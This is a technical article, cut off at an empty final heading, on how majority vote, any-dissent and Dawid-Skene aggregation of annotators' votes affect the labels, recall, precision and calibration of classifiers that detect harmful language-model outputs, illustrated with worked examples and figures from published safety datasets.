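# Dawid-Skene aggregation and any-dissent rules for labelling harmful model outputs: effects on classifier recall, precision and calibration

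## Annotators' votes and the errors in a safety label

A safety classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that estimates whether another language model's output is harmful. Developers use these classifiers to block harmful outputs before users see them and to measure how often a new model produces them. A classifier learns from examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Several annotators, who may be people or models, each vote on whether an output is safe. They often disagree, so whoever builds the dataset needs a rule for turning their votes into one label.

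Suppose a student asks a chatbot about propaganda in the 1930s, and the reply explains the history and quotes some slurs from newspapers of the time. Three annotators judge the reply under a policy that forbids offensive language. Two vote "safe" because the reply quotes the slurs in order to teach, and the third votes "unsafe" because the slurs appear in it. Majority vote labels the reply safe. The any-dissent rule labels it unsafe because one objection is enough, and a classifier trained on that label would learn the opposite from the same text. The Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, could produce either label, depending on which annotator objected.

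The chatbot is invented, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in policy, using educational quotation as its example of a case that a ban on "offensive language" does not settle.

Nobody seems to have published a study that directly compares these rules on harmful model outputs. A comparison has to rely on arithmetic, experiments in related tasks such as hate speech detection, and measurements of safety classifiers that differ in more than their labelling rule.

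### Counting the errors

The true label of an output is the verdict that a careful, fully informed reader would reach under the policy. Researchers cannot look it up, so they use a substitute. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, took 660 responses that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, had flagged and 660 that it had not. Three trained annotators judged each response, and MLCommons used their majority vote in place of the true label.

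| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier raised an alarm | 358 | 302 | 660 |
| No alarm | 88 | 572 | 660 |
| Total | 446 | 874 | 1,320 |

*Recall* is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 358 of 446, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 358 of 660, or 54%.

The same arithmetic works for an annotator's "unsafe" votes, called *flags* here. If the top row held one annotator's flags instead of LlamaGuard's alarms, that annotator's *sensitivity*, the share of truly unsafe items the annotator flags, would be 358 out of 446. The annotator's *specificity*, the share of truly safe items the annotator does not flag, would be 572 out of 874, or 65%. A labelling rule also has a sensitivity and a specificity, found by comparing its labels with the true ones.

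*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are truly unsafe. It is 34% in the table only because MLCommons drew half the sample from responses that LlamaGuard had flagged. In the full set of 560,170 responses, LlamaGuard flagged 4.8%. If each half of the sample represents its part of the full set, weighting the two rows to match gives a prevalence of roughly 15%. Precision stays at 54%, but recall falls from 80% to about 17%, because the unflagged responses, which contain the misses, now have about twenty times the weight of the flagged ones. Interpreting a recall figure therefore requires knowing how the researchers chose the test items.

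Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm when the score passes a *decision threshold*. A classifier has good *calibration* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are unsafe. A classifier that gave every item in the top row a score of 0.54 and every item in the bottom row 0.13 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this sample, and any threshold between the two scores would reproduce the table. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would set off an alarm on all 1,320 responses, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 34%, but it wouldn't affect calibration because the scores would stay the same.

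### Three rules

**Majority vote** gives an output the label that more than half of its annotators chose. With two options, ties are possible only when the number of annotators is even, and the dataset builder then has to say how they are handled. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people judge each item and counted 5–5 splits as not agreeing with the benchmark's own label.

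The **any-dissent** rule labels an output unsafe if at least one annotator flags it. It is the k = 1 case of the k-of-n rules, which label an output unsafe if at least k of its n annotators flag it. With three annotators, majority vote is the k = 2 case, so the two rules differ only when one annotator flags the output and the other two vote "safe".

Under an any-dissent rule, one flag is enough to label an output unsafe, even if nine other annotators vote "safe". Adding annotators can therefore change a label from safe to unsafe but never the reverse, whereas under majority vote it can change the label in either direction.

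**The Dawid-Skene model** weighs each vote by the record of the annotator who cast it. Write π for the prevalence, and s and c for an annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Let v be 1 if annotator j flags the output and 0 otherwise. The posterior, meaning the probability that the output is truly unsafe given its votes, is

$$p=\frac{\pi A}{\pi A+(1-\pi)B},\qquad A=\prod_j s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j},\qquad B=\prod_j (1-c_j)^{v_j}c_j^{1-v_j}.$$

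A is the chance of seeing these votes on an unsafe output, and B is the chance on a safe one. Both products assume that, given the true label, annotators err independently of one another. The model assigns the more probable class, so it labels the output unsafe when p exceeds one half. It estimates π, s and c from the votes alone.

The label for the history lesson can depend on how often the objector flags safe outputs. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe. The two annotators who voted "safe" each catch half of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, while the objector catches 80% of the unsafe outputs. If the objector flags 1% of safe outputs, the posterior probability that the lesson is unsafe is 0.71 and the label is "unsafe". If the objector flags 20% of safe outputs, the posterior drops to 0.11 and the label is "safe".

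The same logic can settle a split between two annotators, when there is no majority. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to merge two language models' labels for code comments, though the researchers also gave the aggregation model 400 human annotations to start from.

### How datasets combine votes in practice

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 100 blatantly dangerous prompts to 15 language models and collected 3,000 responses. Three trained annotators judged every response against a written guideline. They agreed unanimously on 2,750 responses (92%), and the rest were settled by majority, which gave 608 unsafe responses in total (20%). An any-dissent rule could have added at most the 250 disputed responses, bringing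 the total to 858 (29%). Even with agreement this high, the choice of rule could raise the reported unsafe rate by up to 41%.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a training dataset from Nvidia, used two majority votes to label responses. At least three people labelled each conversation as a whole, and the majority decided whether it was safe. A conversation can be unsafe because of the user's request even if the model refused it, so a panel of three language models then labelled the response in each unsafe conversation separately, again by majority. A response is therefore labelled unsafe only if the human majority labels the conversation unsafe and the model majority labels the response unsafe, which is close to the opposite of an any-dissent rule. The harm categories for a response do follow an "any" rule, since they combine all three models' lists, but they don't affect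 whether the response is labelled unsafe.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) likewise required two of three crowd workers to agree wherever people did the labelling. Surveys suggest these cases are typical. Of the hate speech datasets reviewed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 48 use a simple majority, 27 use extra annotators, nine exclude disputed items and eight use meetings to resolve disagreements. Only a couple use another threshold for the positive label.

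Dawid-Skene is rarer still. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of these, 314 reported human annotation or validation, and only three reported any probabilistic aggregation. *DialToM* (2026), which tests whether models can follow the mental states of people in a dialogue, does take its final labels from Dawid-Skene, but it is not a safety dataset.

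At least one dataset of model-written text lets a single annotator decide a label. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) contains conversations in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, plays a speaker with objectionable views and crowd workers reply. Three workers rated each conversation as casual, needing caution, or needing intervention, a class for emergencies such as threats of suicide. One vote for intervention is enough to assign that label, on the grounds that such cases "cannot be missed". A conversation is labelled casual only if all three workers agree. The remaining conversations get one of three grades, from "possibly" to plain "needs caution", depending on whether one, two or three workers voted for caution. For these milder harms, the dataset therefore keeps the vote count that a strict any-dissent rule would discard.

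*Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) applied a simple any-dissent rule to 21,000 tweets. Three volunteers judged each tweet, and it was labelled toxic if at least one of them judged it toxic. This rule labelled 9,255 tweets (44%) toxic. With the same votes, requiring at least two volunteers to agree reduces the count to 4,424 (21%), and requiring all three reduces it to 1,490 (7%). Leite and colleagues thought the one-vote threshold suitable for a system that alerts human moderators, but risky for one that removes posts by itself.

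Intermediate thresholds are used for triage. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used three language models to screen 43,851 conversations with AI companions, then passed the 8,666 that at least two of them flagged to three more models.

### From votes to a test result

An aggregation rule combines annotators' votes on an output into a label, and a classifier is trained on many such labels. The classifier scores each new output and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A test then compares the classifier's decisions with reference labels, which come from a separate set of votes. Any of these steps can be made more cautious.

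An "any" rule can apply within one rater's answers, before verdicts are combined across raters. In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), a rater answers 16 or 24 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" makes that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This makes each rater more likely to flag a conversation, but leaves open how to combine the raters' verdicts.

Training pulls a classifier's scores towards its labels, so if 30% of the outputs of some kind are labelled unsafe, the score for that kind drifts towards 0.3, whatever rule produced the labels. A dataset builder can also keep majority labels and make the classifier more cautious afterwards, as MLCommons did in *AILuminate* (2025), a later version of its benchmark. MLCommons fine-tuned its evaluators, the classifiers that grade responses, on simple-majority labels from three raters. It then tuned their thresholds and combined several of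 them by a confidential formula, chosen mainly to keep unsafe responses from passing as safe. As a result, the combined evaluators marked safe responses unsafe at a high rate. Instead of choosing one formula, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) reports two figures for each chatbot, the share of replies that at least one safety tool marked unsafe and the share that all the tools did.

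The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier that lets whoever deploys it decide how to treat disputed content. The team trained models on different mixes of the data and gave a third label, "controversial", to examples on which the models' predictions conflicted. The finished classifier can output that label too. Its strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The team scored both modes by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, and which mode scored higher depended on the test set's labels. On the user prompts of one public test set, Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

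The rule used to set the reference labels therefore matters even to people who don't train classifiers. Vidgen and colleagues used their majority labels to grade five safety filters, the best of which was 89% accurate. Relabelling by any-dissent would have changed up to 250 of the 3,000 reference labels, which could shift a filter's measured accuracy by up to eight points. *WildGuard* (2024) let its three annotators answer "unsure" and left out items on which no two of them agreed, so its test set lacks some of the hardest cases.

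### Mistakes and disputed standards

The calculations above treat a minority vote as either spotting harm the majority missed or making an error. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement: annotators may misread the task or carry it out badly, the policy may be vague, or people may hold different views about what is harmful. Better training and checking help with the first, and clearer wording helps with the second. The third requires a decision about whose views should count. Clarifying a policy often means taking a side, so the last two are hard to separate. For a labelling rule, the most important distinction is therefore between annotator error and a dispute over the standard itself.

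Annotators' plain mistakes are easiest to see when the policy is precise. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience judged whether a written access policy allowed each of 200 requests. They agreed on 186. Discussion of the other 14 overturned the majority in three cases, so the outvoted annotator was sometimes right. However, 14 cases is a small sample, and discussion can tire people into agreeing as well as correct their mistakes.

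In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of posts annotated for hate speech, is between "hateful" and "merely offensive". They take this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for what counts as hateful. That is plausible, although careless annotators would also confuse neighbouring categories more often than distant ones.

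Agreement statistics do not separate the two causes either. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.83 for the responses in *SimpleSafetyTests* and 0.50 for response harm in *WildGuard*. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen and colleagues had revised their guideline over several rounds and told annotators to apply it rather than their own beliefs. This probably raised agreement, but their prompts were also far more clear-cut than those in *WildGuard*.

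Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful when an annotator has made a slip, because there is a true label to recover. If the policy doesn't settle a case, the columns of the table depend on who fills them in, and an annotator with a stricter standard looks the same as one who makes many false objections. The three people who read the history lesson may all have read it carefully, and adding a fourth vote would not settle whether the policy covers quotation.

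## How Dawid-Skene estimates the true label from the votes

The Dawid-Skene model comes from medicine, where two doctors can record the same patient differently and nobody can check who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the records alone. According to *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020), the data came from five anaesthetists who used the same completed forms to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded every patient three times, so each patient had seven grades.

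Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true grades nor the anaesthetists' error rates. With the true grades, they could have found each anaesthetist's error rates by counting mistakes, and with the error rates, they could have worked out each patient's most probable grade using Bayes' rule. Their method starts with a guess at one, uses it to calculate the other, and alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing.

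### The model and its two steps

In the model, each item has one true class, and each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each possible answer for each true class. The table is four by four for a four-point scale and two by two for safe and unsafe labels. Each row adds up to 1, so in the two-by-two table the annotator's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* determine all four entries.

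Let A and B be the two products defined earlier, the chance of an item's votes if it is unsafe and if it is safe, now calculated for each item *i*. The probability of all the votes in a dataset of N items, called the likelihood, is

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[\pi A_i+(1-\pi)B_i\right].$$

Dawid and Skene looked for the values of π, *s* and *c* that make this number as large as possible. No formula gives the answer directly, so they used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first puts the current estimates into the earlier formula to get each item's posterior *p*. The second re-estimates the prevalence and each annotator's error rates from those posteriors and the votes *v*:

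$$\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i,\qquad s_j=\frac{\sum_i p_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad c_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)(1-v_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

These are ordinary counts, except that each output is split between the two classes according to its posterior. An output with a 0.74 posterior probability of being unsafe counts as 0.74 of an unsafe output and 0.26 of a safe one. No round can lower the likelihood of the observed votes, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure".

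Dawid-Skene needs at least three annotators unless it has extra information. Three annotators' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator). Two annotators give only three numbers for five unknowns, so a project with two needs extra information, such as the human annotations in the GitHub study.

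### One round by hand

Suppose the starting guesses are that 5% of outputs are unsafe and that three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. For an output with one flag, πA is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20², or 0.0016, and (1 − π)B is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0429. The posterior is 0.0016 divided by their sum, or 3.6%. The same calculation gives about 0.05% for no flags, 74% for two and 99.5% for three.

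Suppose a dataset has four outputs with the votes 000, 100, 110 and 111, where 1 is a flag and the digits follow the order of the annotators. The four posterior probabilities of being unsafe add up to 1.77, so the second step estimates the prevalence as 1.77 out of 4, or 0.44. Annotator 3 flagged only the last output, whose posterior is 0.995, so that annotator's new sensitivity is 0.995 out of 1.77, or 0.56. The expected number of safe outputs is 4 − 1.77, or 2.23. Annotator 1 voted "safe" only on the first output, so that annotator's specificity drops to about 1 out of 2.23, or 0.45.

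The last two columns of the table show how much each vote changes the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), that an output is unsafe, given these error rates. A flag multiplies the odds by *s*/(1 − *c*), and a "safe" vote divides them by *c*/(1 − *s*).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | A flag multiplies the odds by | A "safe" vote divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess, all three | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16 | 4.75 |
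| Annotator 1 after one round | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.8 | about 1,600 |
| Annotator 2 after one round | 0.98 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 43 |
| Annotator 3 after one round | 0.56 | 1.00 | about 270 | 2.3 |

Annotators 1 and 3 began with equal weight, but their weights now differ greatly, only because of how their votes compare with everyone else's. Annotator 1 flagged an output that the other two passed, so the model now gives that annotator's flags little weight. Annotator 3 flagged only what everyone flagged, so a flag from that annotator is now almost conclusive evidence of harm. With the new estimates, the posterior for the output with two flags rises from 74% to 84%, and for the output with one flag it falls from 3.6% to 1.5%.

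Four outputs are far too few to support such conclusions. If annotator 3 had also flagged the third output, the first round would have set that annotator's sensitivity at 0.98 instead of 0.56. Further rounds make the problem worse by pushing every posterior towards 0 or 1. In the final estimates, annotator 2 makes no errors, annotator 1 catches every unsafe output but also flags half of the safe ones, and annotator 3 flags no safe outputs but misses half of the unsafe ones.

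### What each vote is worth

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j\left[v_j\ln\frac{s_j}{1-c_j}+(1-v_j)\ln\frac{1-s_j}{c_j}\right].$$

The posterior therefore comes from a weighted vote. Changing one annotator's vote from "safe" to "unsafe" raises the log-odds by ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) describe this amount as the annotator's weight in *Learning From Crowds*. At the starting guess, the weight is 1.39 + 2.94, or 4.33.

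An annotator's weight is zero when their sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 (Raykar and Yu, 2012, *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*). For example, someone who flags a random 10% of outputs without reading them has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.90, so their votes don't affect the estimate. If the sum is below 1, the weight is negative and a flag counts as evidence that the output is safe. An annotator who misread the instructions and swapped the two answers can therefore still be useful.

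If all annotators have the same error rates, only the number of flags matters and the model becomes a k-of-n rule. With three annotators at sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 and a cut-off of one half, k is 2 for any prevalence between about 2% and 58%, so the model and majority vote give identical labels. Below that range, even two flags leave the posterior under one half. Moving the cut-off also changes k. For any odd number of equally good annotators, the model matches majority vote exactly if unsafe and safe outputs are equally common and sensitivity equals specificity. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a similar result for language models with equal accuracy and uses it to justify majority voting over repeated answers from a single model.

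Dawid-Skene's gain over majority vote comes from differences between annotators. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with the result that, if each voter has a known chance *a* of being right, the best rule weights the vote by ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). When the two classes are equally common, one annotator who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are right 60% of the time. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, construct a case in which most annotators guess at random. In that case, majority vote keeps making errors however many annotators are added, while Dawid-Skene's errors shrink exponentially. They also found that majority vote is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong. The assumption of independent errors is an obvious worry with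 panels of language models, which can agree "for the same wrong reason" (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*).

### The case for posteriors over agreement scores

Dataset builders usually report an agreement score such as kappa as evidence that their labels are good. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter argued that builders should instead fit a Dawid-Skene model and report its posteriors. They pointed out that agreement is a poor measure of accuracy because annotators can agree on a mistake. If two people independently make a two-way choice and are each right 80% of the time, both will be wrong on 4% of items, and those items will count as agreement. The score also doesn't show which annotator is better or which labels are doubtful.

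Kappa also falls when one class is rare, even if the annotators are good. Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate this with two annotators who are 90% accurate on a task where one class makes up 95% of the items. They calculate a chance-adjusted agreement of −0.053, which is too low because it treats 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. If the two annotators err independently and are equally accurate on both classes, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25. The corrected value still supports Passonneau and Carpenter's point, since it is half of what *WildGuard* reported for response harm despite the annotators' high accuracy.

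Passonneau and Carpenter studied 45 English words whose meaning depends on the sentence. Trained students had already chosen a dictionary sense for each word in about 1,000 sentences, usually with one student per sentence. Where several students had labelled the same sentences, they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 untrained online workers and fitted the model. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the resulting labels had a posterior probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for each label from the students.

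The cost saving is impressive, but much of the certainty probably comes from the number of votes. Suppose 25 independent annotators choose between two equally common classes and are each right only 70% of the time. They will typically split about 17 to 8, which gives the larger side a posterior of 0.9995. If three such annotators split two to one, the posterior is only 0.70. Most of the safety datasets described earlier have only a few votes per output, so they would get far fewer near-certain labels from annotators of the same quality. Labels with a posterior of 0.99 are also right 99% of the time only if the model's assumptions hold, and Passonneau and Carpenter had no known true labels to check this against. Even so, users of a dataset can use posteriors to discount or drop the doubtful labels, which they can't do with a single kappa for the whole dataset.

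### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid-Skene uses only the votes, not the text of the output. Raykar and colleagues extended it by training a classifier inside the loop. The first step uses the classifier's probability for each item in place of the overall prevalence π. The second step retrains the classifier on the new posteriors as soft labels and updates the error rates as before. In the running example, an output with one flag had a posterior of 3.6%. If the classifier gave that output a 50% chance of being unsafe, the posterior would be 41%.

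Raykar and colleagues tested joint training on 2,115 regions of mammograms, for which biopsies had established whether there was cancer. Five simulated radiologists supplied the labels, two of them good and three only slightly better than chance. The classifiers were measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random cancerous region above a random harmless one. Joint training reached 0.913, while training on majority-vote labels gave 0.882 and training on the biopsy results gave 0.915. In another comparison, a two-step version that estimated the labels from the votes and then trained a classifier on the posteriors reached 0.884, against 0.905 for joint training. The difference matters for safety classifiers because developers who train on a finished dataset are using the two-step version.

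These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated radiologists followed exactly the error model that the method assumes, and the first set of AUCs comes from the training data. A second test used real votes from four radiologists on 75 breast lesions. Joint training reached an AUC of 0.879 on held-out lesions, compared with 0.828 for training on majority votes and 0.909 for training on biopsy labels. The estimated labels were hardly better than the majority vote, with AUCs of 0.944 and 0.937. Only 28 of the lesions were malignant, so the difference between the classifiers could be due to chance.

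Joint training also lets the classifier's predictions influence its own training labels. At a prevalence of 5%, an output with two flags has a posterior of 74%. If the classifier fails to recognise that type of harm and scores the output at 0.1%, the posterior drops to 5%, and the next round of training reinforces the error. Another obstacle is the computation needed to retrain the classifier in every round. Raykar and colleagues used logistic regression, which trains quickly, but many safety classifiers are language models, which take much longer to train.

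### Too few votes and too few unsafe outputs

The model needs enough votes from each annotator to estimate that annotator's error rates. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined ratings from panels of five language models and compared the results with human ratings. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a plain average of the ratings on all three benchmarks. On translations, for example, its correlation with the human scores was 0.420, against 0.441 for the average. On the full benchmarks, which have between 360 and 19,725 items, it did slightly better than the average on all three. Binary safety labels should need fewer votes, because the model has to estimate only two probabilities per annotator, compared with 20 on a five-point scale.

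For safety labels, the rarity of unsafe outputs is probably the bigger problem. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, an annotator who labels 200 sees about ten unsafe ones. If the annotator catches eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 0.49 to 0.94, even when the true labels are known. The 190 safe outputs give a narrower interval for specificity, from 0.91 to 0.97 if the annotator labels 180 of them safe.

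Poor estimates of sensitivity mainly affect the weight of "safe" votes, which can outweigh a single flag. Suppose an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags an output, and two others with the same specificity vote "safe". The posterior probability that the output is unsafe is 0.3% if those two have a sensitivity of 0.94, but 20% if their sensitivity is 0.49. Ten unsafe outputs per annotator are too few to distinguish between these two sensitivities.

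With very little data, an estimate can reach exactly 0 or 1, as happened in the four-output example. Gao and Zhou warn that it then stays there, however the other estimates change. If an annotator's estimated specificity is 1, their flag alone makes the posterior 100%, even if everyone else votes "safe", so that annotator in effect has a personal any-dissent rule. Extreme estimates can also leave the posterior undefined. If annotator 3 from the example were the only one to flag a fifth output, the formula would divide zero by zero, because the final estimates give zero probability to both a false alarm by annotator 3 and a miss by annotator 1 or 2.

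Gao and Zhou's remedy is to keep every estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1. A more common remedy is a prior, which works like adding a few imaginary ratings to the real ones. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software gives each annotator eight imaginary ratings per true class, 60% of them correct. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, suggests values that amount to six ratings for a two-class task, five of them correct. With the eight-rating prior, annotator 3's flag in the worked example would multiply the odds by about 1.9 instead of 270.

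A prior has the most influence where data are scarcest, which here is in estimating sensitivity. For the annotator who caught eight of ten unsafe outputs, the eight imaginary ratings would lower the estimate from 0.80 to 0.71. The choice of prior therefore partly determines how much a "safe" vote counts. Pullin and colleagues also describe a version that moves each annotator's error rates towards those of the group, so that estimates for people with few votes also draw on other annotators' votes. They report that in earlier tests this version generally predicted better than the original.

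### Swapped classes and poor starting points

Collecting more votes does not show which of the two estimated classes is the harmful one, because swapping the classes leaves the likelihood unchanged. The running example has a prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A prevalence of 95%, a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.20 would fit any set of votes equally well, but with the labels reversed. Gao and Zhou choose between the two by assuming that annotators are right more than half of the time on average. This is usually safe, but it fails if most of them have misunderstood the task.

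The algorithm can also stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting point matters. The worst choice is to assume that every annotator guesses at random, because every posterior then equals the prevalence, the second step again treats the votes as uninformative, and the estimates never change. Raykar and colleagues start from the share of annotators who flagged each item, and suggest running the algorithm from several starting points. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) gets its first estimate of the confusion matrices from a separate statistical method, and reports better results than with random starts.

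Items with known answers help with most of these problems. Raykar and Yu describe the common practice of mixing such items in with the others to check on annotators. In the EM algorithm, the dataset builder fixes the posteriors of these items at 0 or 1 and lets the rest vary. This gives the algorithm a sensible start and settles which class is which. The builder can also include far more unsafe outputs than would turn up by chance. If an annotator flags 80 of 100 known unsafe outputs, the interval for their sensitivity narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87. The builder has to leave these extra items out when estimating the prevalence, and they should be about as hard as ordinary outputs, because blatant cases would make annotators look more sensitive than they are.

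The known answers also have to be right. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurements, warn that assuming a senior clinician never makes mistakes biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If an expert on a safety team wrongly passes a harmful output, the algorithm counts a false alarm against every annotator who correctly flagged it.

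## What any-dissent does to the errors in the labels

The any-dissent rule treats every flag alike, so a dataset builder can apply it without estimating the annotators' error rates, but those rates still determine how many labels are wrong.

The rule mislabels a truly unsafe output only if every annotator misses it. If the annotators err independently, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. A truly safe output keeps its "safe" label only if every annotator passes it. For annotators with sensitivities *s* and specificities *c*, the label's own sensitivity *S* and specificity *C* are therefore

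$$S=1-\prod_j(1-s_j),\qquad C=\prod_j c_j.$$

Without independence, the exact products no longer hold, but the panel's sensitivity is still at least as high as that of its most sensitive member, and its specificity is still no higher than that of its least specific member.

For a k-of-n rule with *n* equally good annotators, the number of flags, *m*, follows a binomial distribution, so the rule's sensitivity and its false-flag rate (the share of safe outputs that it labels unsafe) are

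$$S_k=\sum_{m=k}^{n}\binom{n}{m}s^m(1-s)^{n-m},\qquad F_k=\sum_{m=k}^{n}\binom{n}{m}(1-c)^m c^{n-m}.$$

Under any-dissent, the false-flag rate *F* is 1 − *c*ⁿ. The share of "unsafe" labels that are correct also depends on the prevalence π and is π*S* / (π*S* + (1 − π)*F*).

### Three annotators and 10,000 outputs

In the running example, 5% of outputs are unsafe, so 10,000 outputs include 500 unsafe and 9,500 safe ones. Each annotator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

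| Rule | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs labelled unsafe | All outputs labelled unsafe | "Unsafe" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 400 (80%) | 475 (5.0%) | 875 (8.8%) | 46% |
| Any-dissent, three annotators | 496 (99.2%) | 1,355 (14.3%) | 1,851 (18.5%) | 27% |
| Majority, three annotators | 448 (89.6%) | 69 (0.7%) | 517 (5.2%) | 87% |
| All three must flag | 256 (51.2%) | 1 (0.01%) | 257 (2.6%) | 99.5% |

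Switching from majority vote to any-dissent catches 48 more unsafe outputs but mislabels 1,286 more safe ones, about 27 for each extra catch. This ratio follows from the earlier 3.6% posterior probability that an output with one flag is unsafe. By total errors, adding two annotators and applying any-dissent produces worse labels than using one annotator alone, with 1,359 wrong labels against 575. Majority vote gets 121 wrong.

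Any-dissent makes the "safe" labels more accurate. About one in 2,000 of them is wrong, compared with one in 180 under majority vote. Someone who needs reliably harmless examples might accept the tradeoff.

The number of false flags depends heavily on the annotators' specificity. If each annotator wrongly flagged 1% of safe outputs instead of 5%, the any-dissent rule would mislabel 3.0% of safe outputs, and 64% of its "unsafe" labels would be right. That difference of four percentage points is easy to overlook in a pilot study, but it more than doubles the precision of the labels.

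### Larger panels

If error rates stay the same, adding annotators to a majority vote reduces both missed unsafe outputs and false flags. Under any-dissent, extra annotators soon stop finding more unsafe outputs but continue to add false flags.

| Annotators | Any-dissent: unsafe outputs caught | Any-dissent: safe outputs labelled unsafe | Any-dissent: "unsafe" labels that are right | Majority: unsafe outputs caught | Majority: safe outputs labelled unsafe |
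|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 14.3% | 27% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 19% | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 37.0% | 12% | 98.0% | 0.003% |

Under any-dissent, going from three annotators to nine catches the last four unsafe outputs in 10,000 outputs but mislabels another 2,158 safe ones. If the nine annotators err independently, requiring three flags instead of one catches 99.97% of unsafe outputs and mislabels only 0.8% of safe ones, which is better than three-person any-dissent on both measures.

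Panel size matters most when it varies within one dataset. AEGIS2.0 had at least three people label each conversation, so some conversations could have more votes than others. Suppose a builder sends medical answers to nine annotators and cooking answers to three. Any-dissent would label 37% of the safe medical answers unsafe but only 14% of the safe cooking answers, and a classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat medical language as a sign of harm. The builder can avoid this by using the same number of randomly chosen votes for every item, or by raising *k* for items with more votes. Extra votes collected only to settle disagreements don't cause the problem, because the first unsafe vote has already made the label unsafe.

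### One careless annotator

Suppose one of the three annotators skims the outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. Under any-dissent, the panel's specificity drops to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.63, so 37% of safe outputs are mislabelled and only 12% of the "unsafe" labels are right. Majority vote mislabels 3.1% of safe outputs, because a careless flag has no effect unless another annotator makes the same mistake. If an annotator flagged everything, any-dissent would label every output they reviewed "unsafe".

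With this annotator in the pool, a Dawid-Skene model given all the error rates would label an output unsafe only when both careful annotators flagged it. The false-flag rate would fall to 0.25%, and total errors would fall from 3.5% of outputs under majority vote to 2.0%. However, the model would catch only 64% of unsafe outputs, compared with 90% under majority vote. Unsafe outputs are so rare here that minimising total errors can mean missing more of them.

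### Committees of language models

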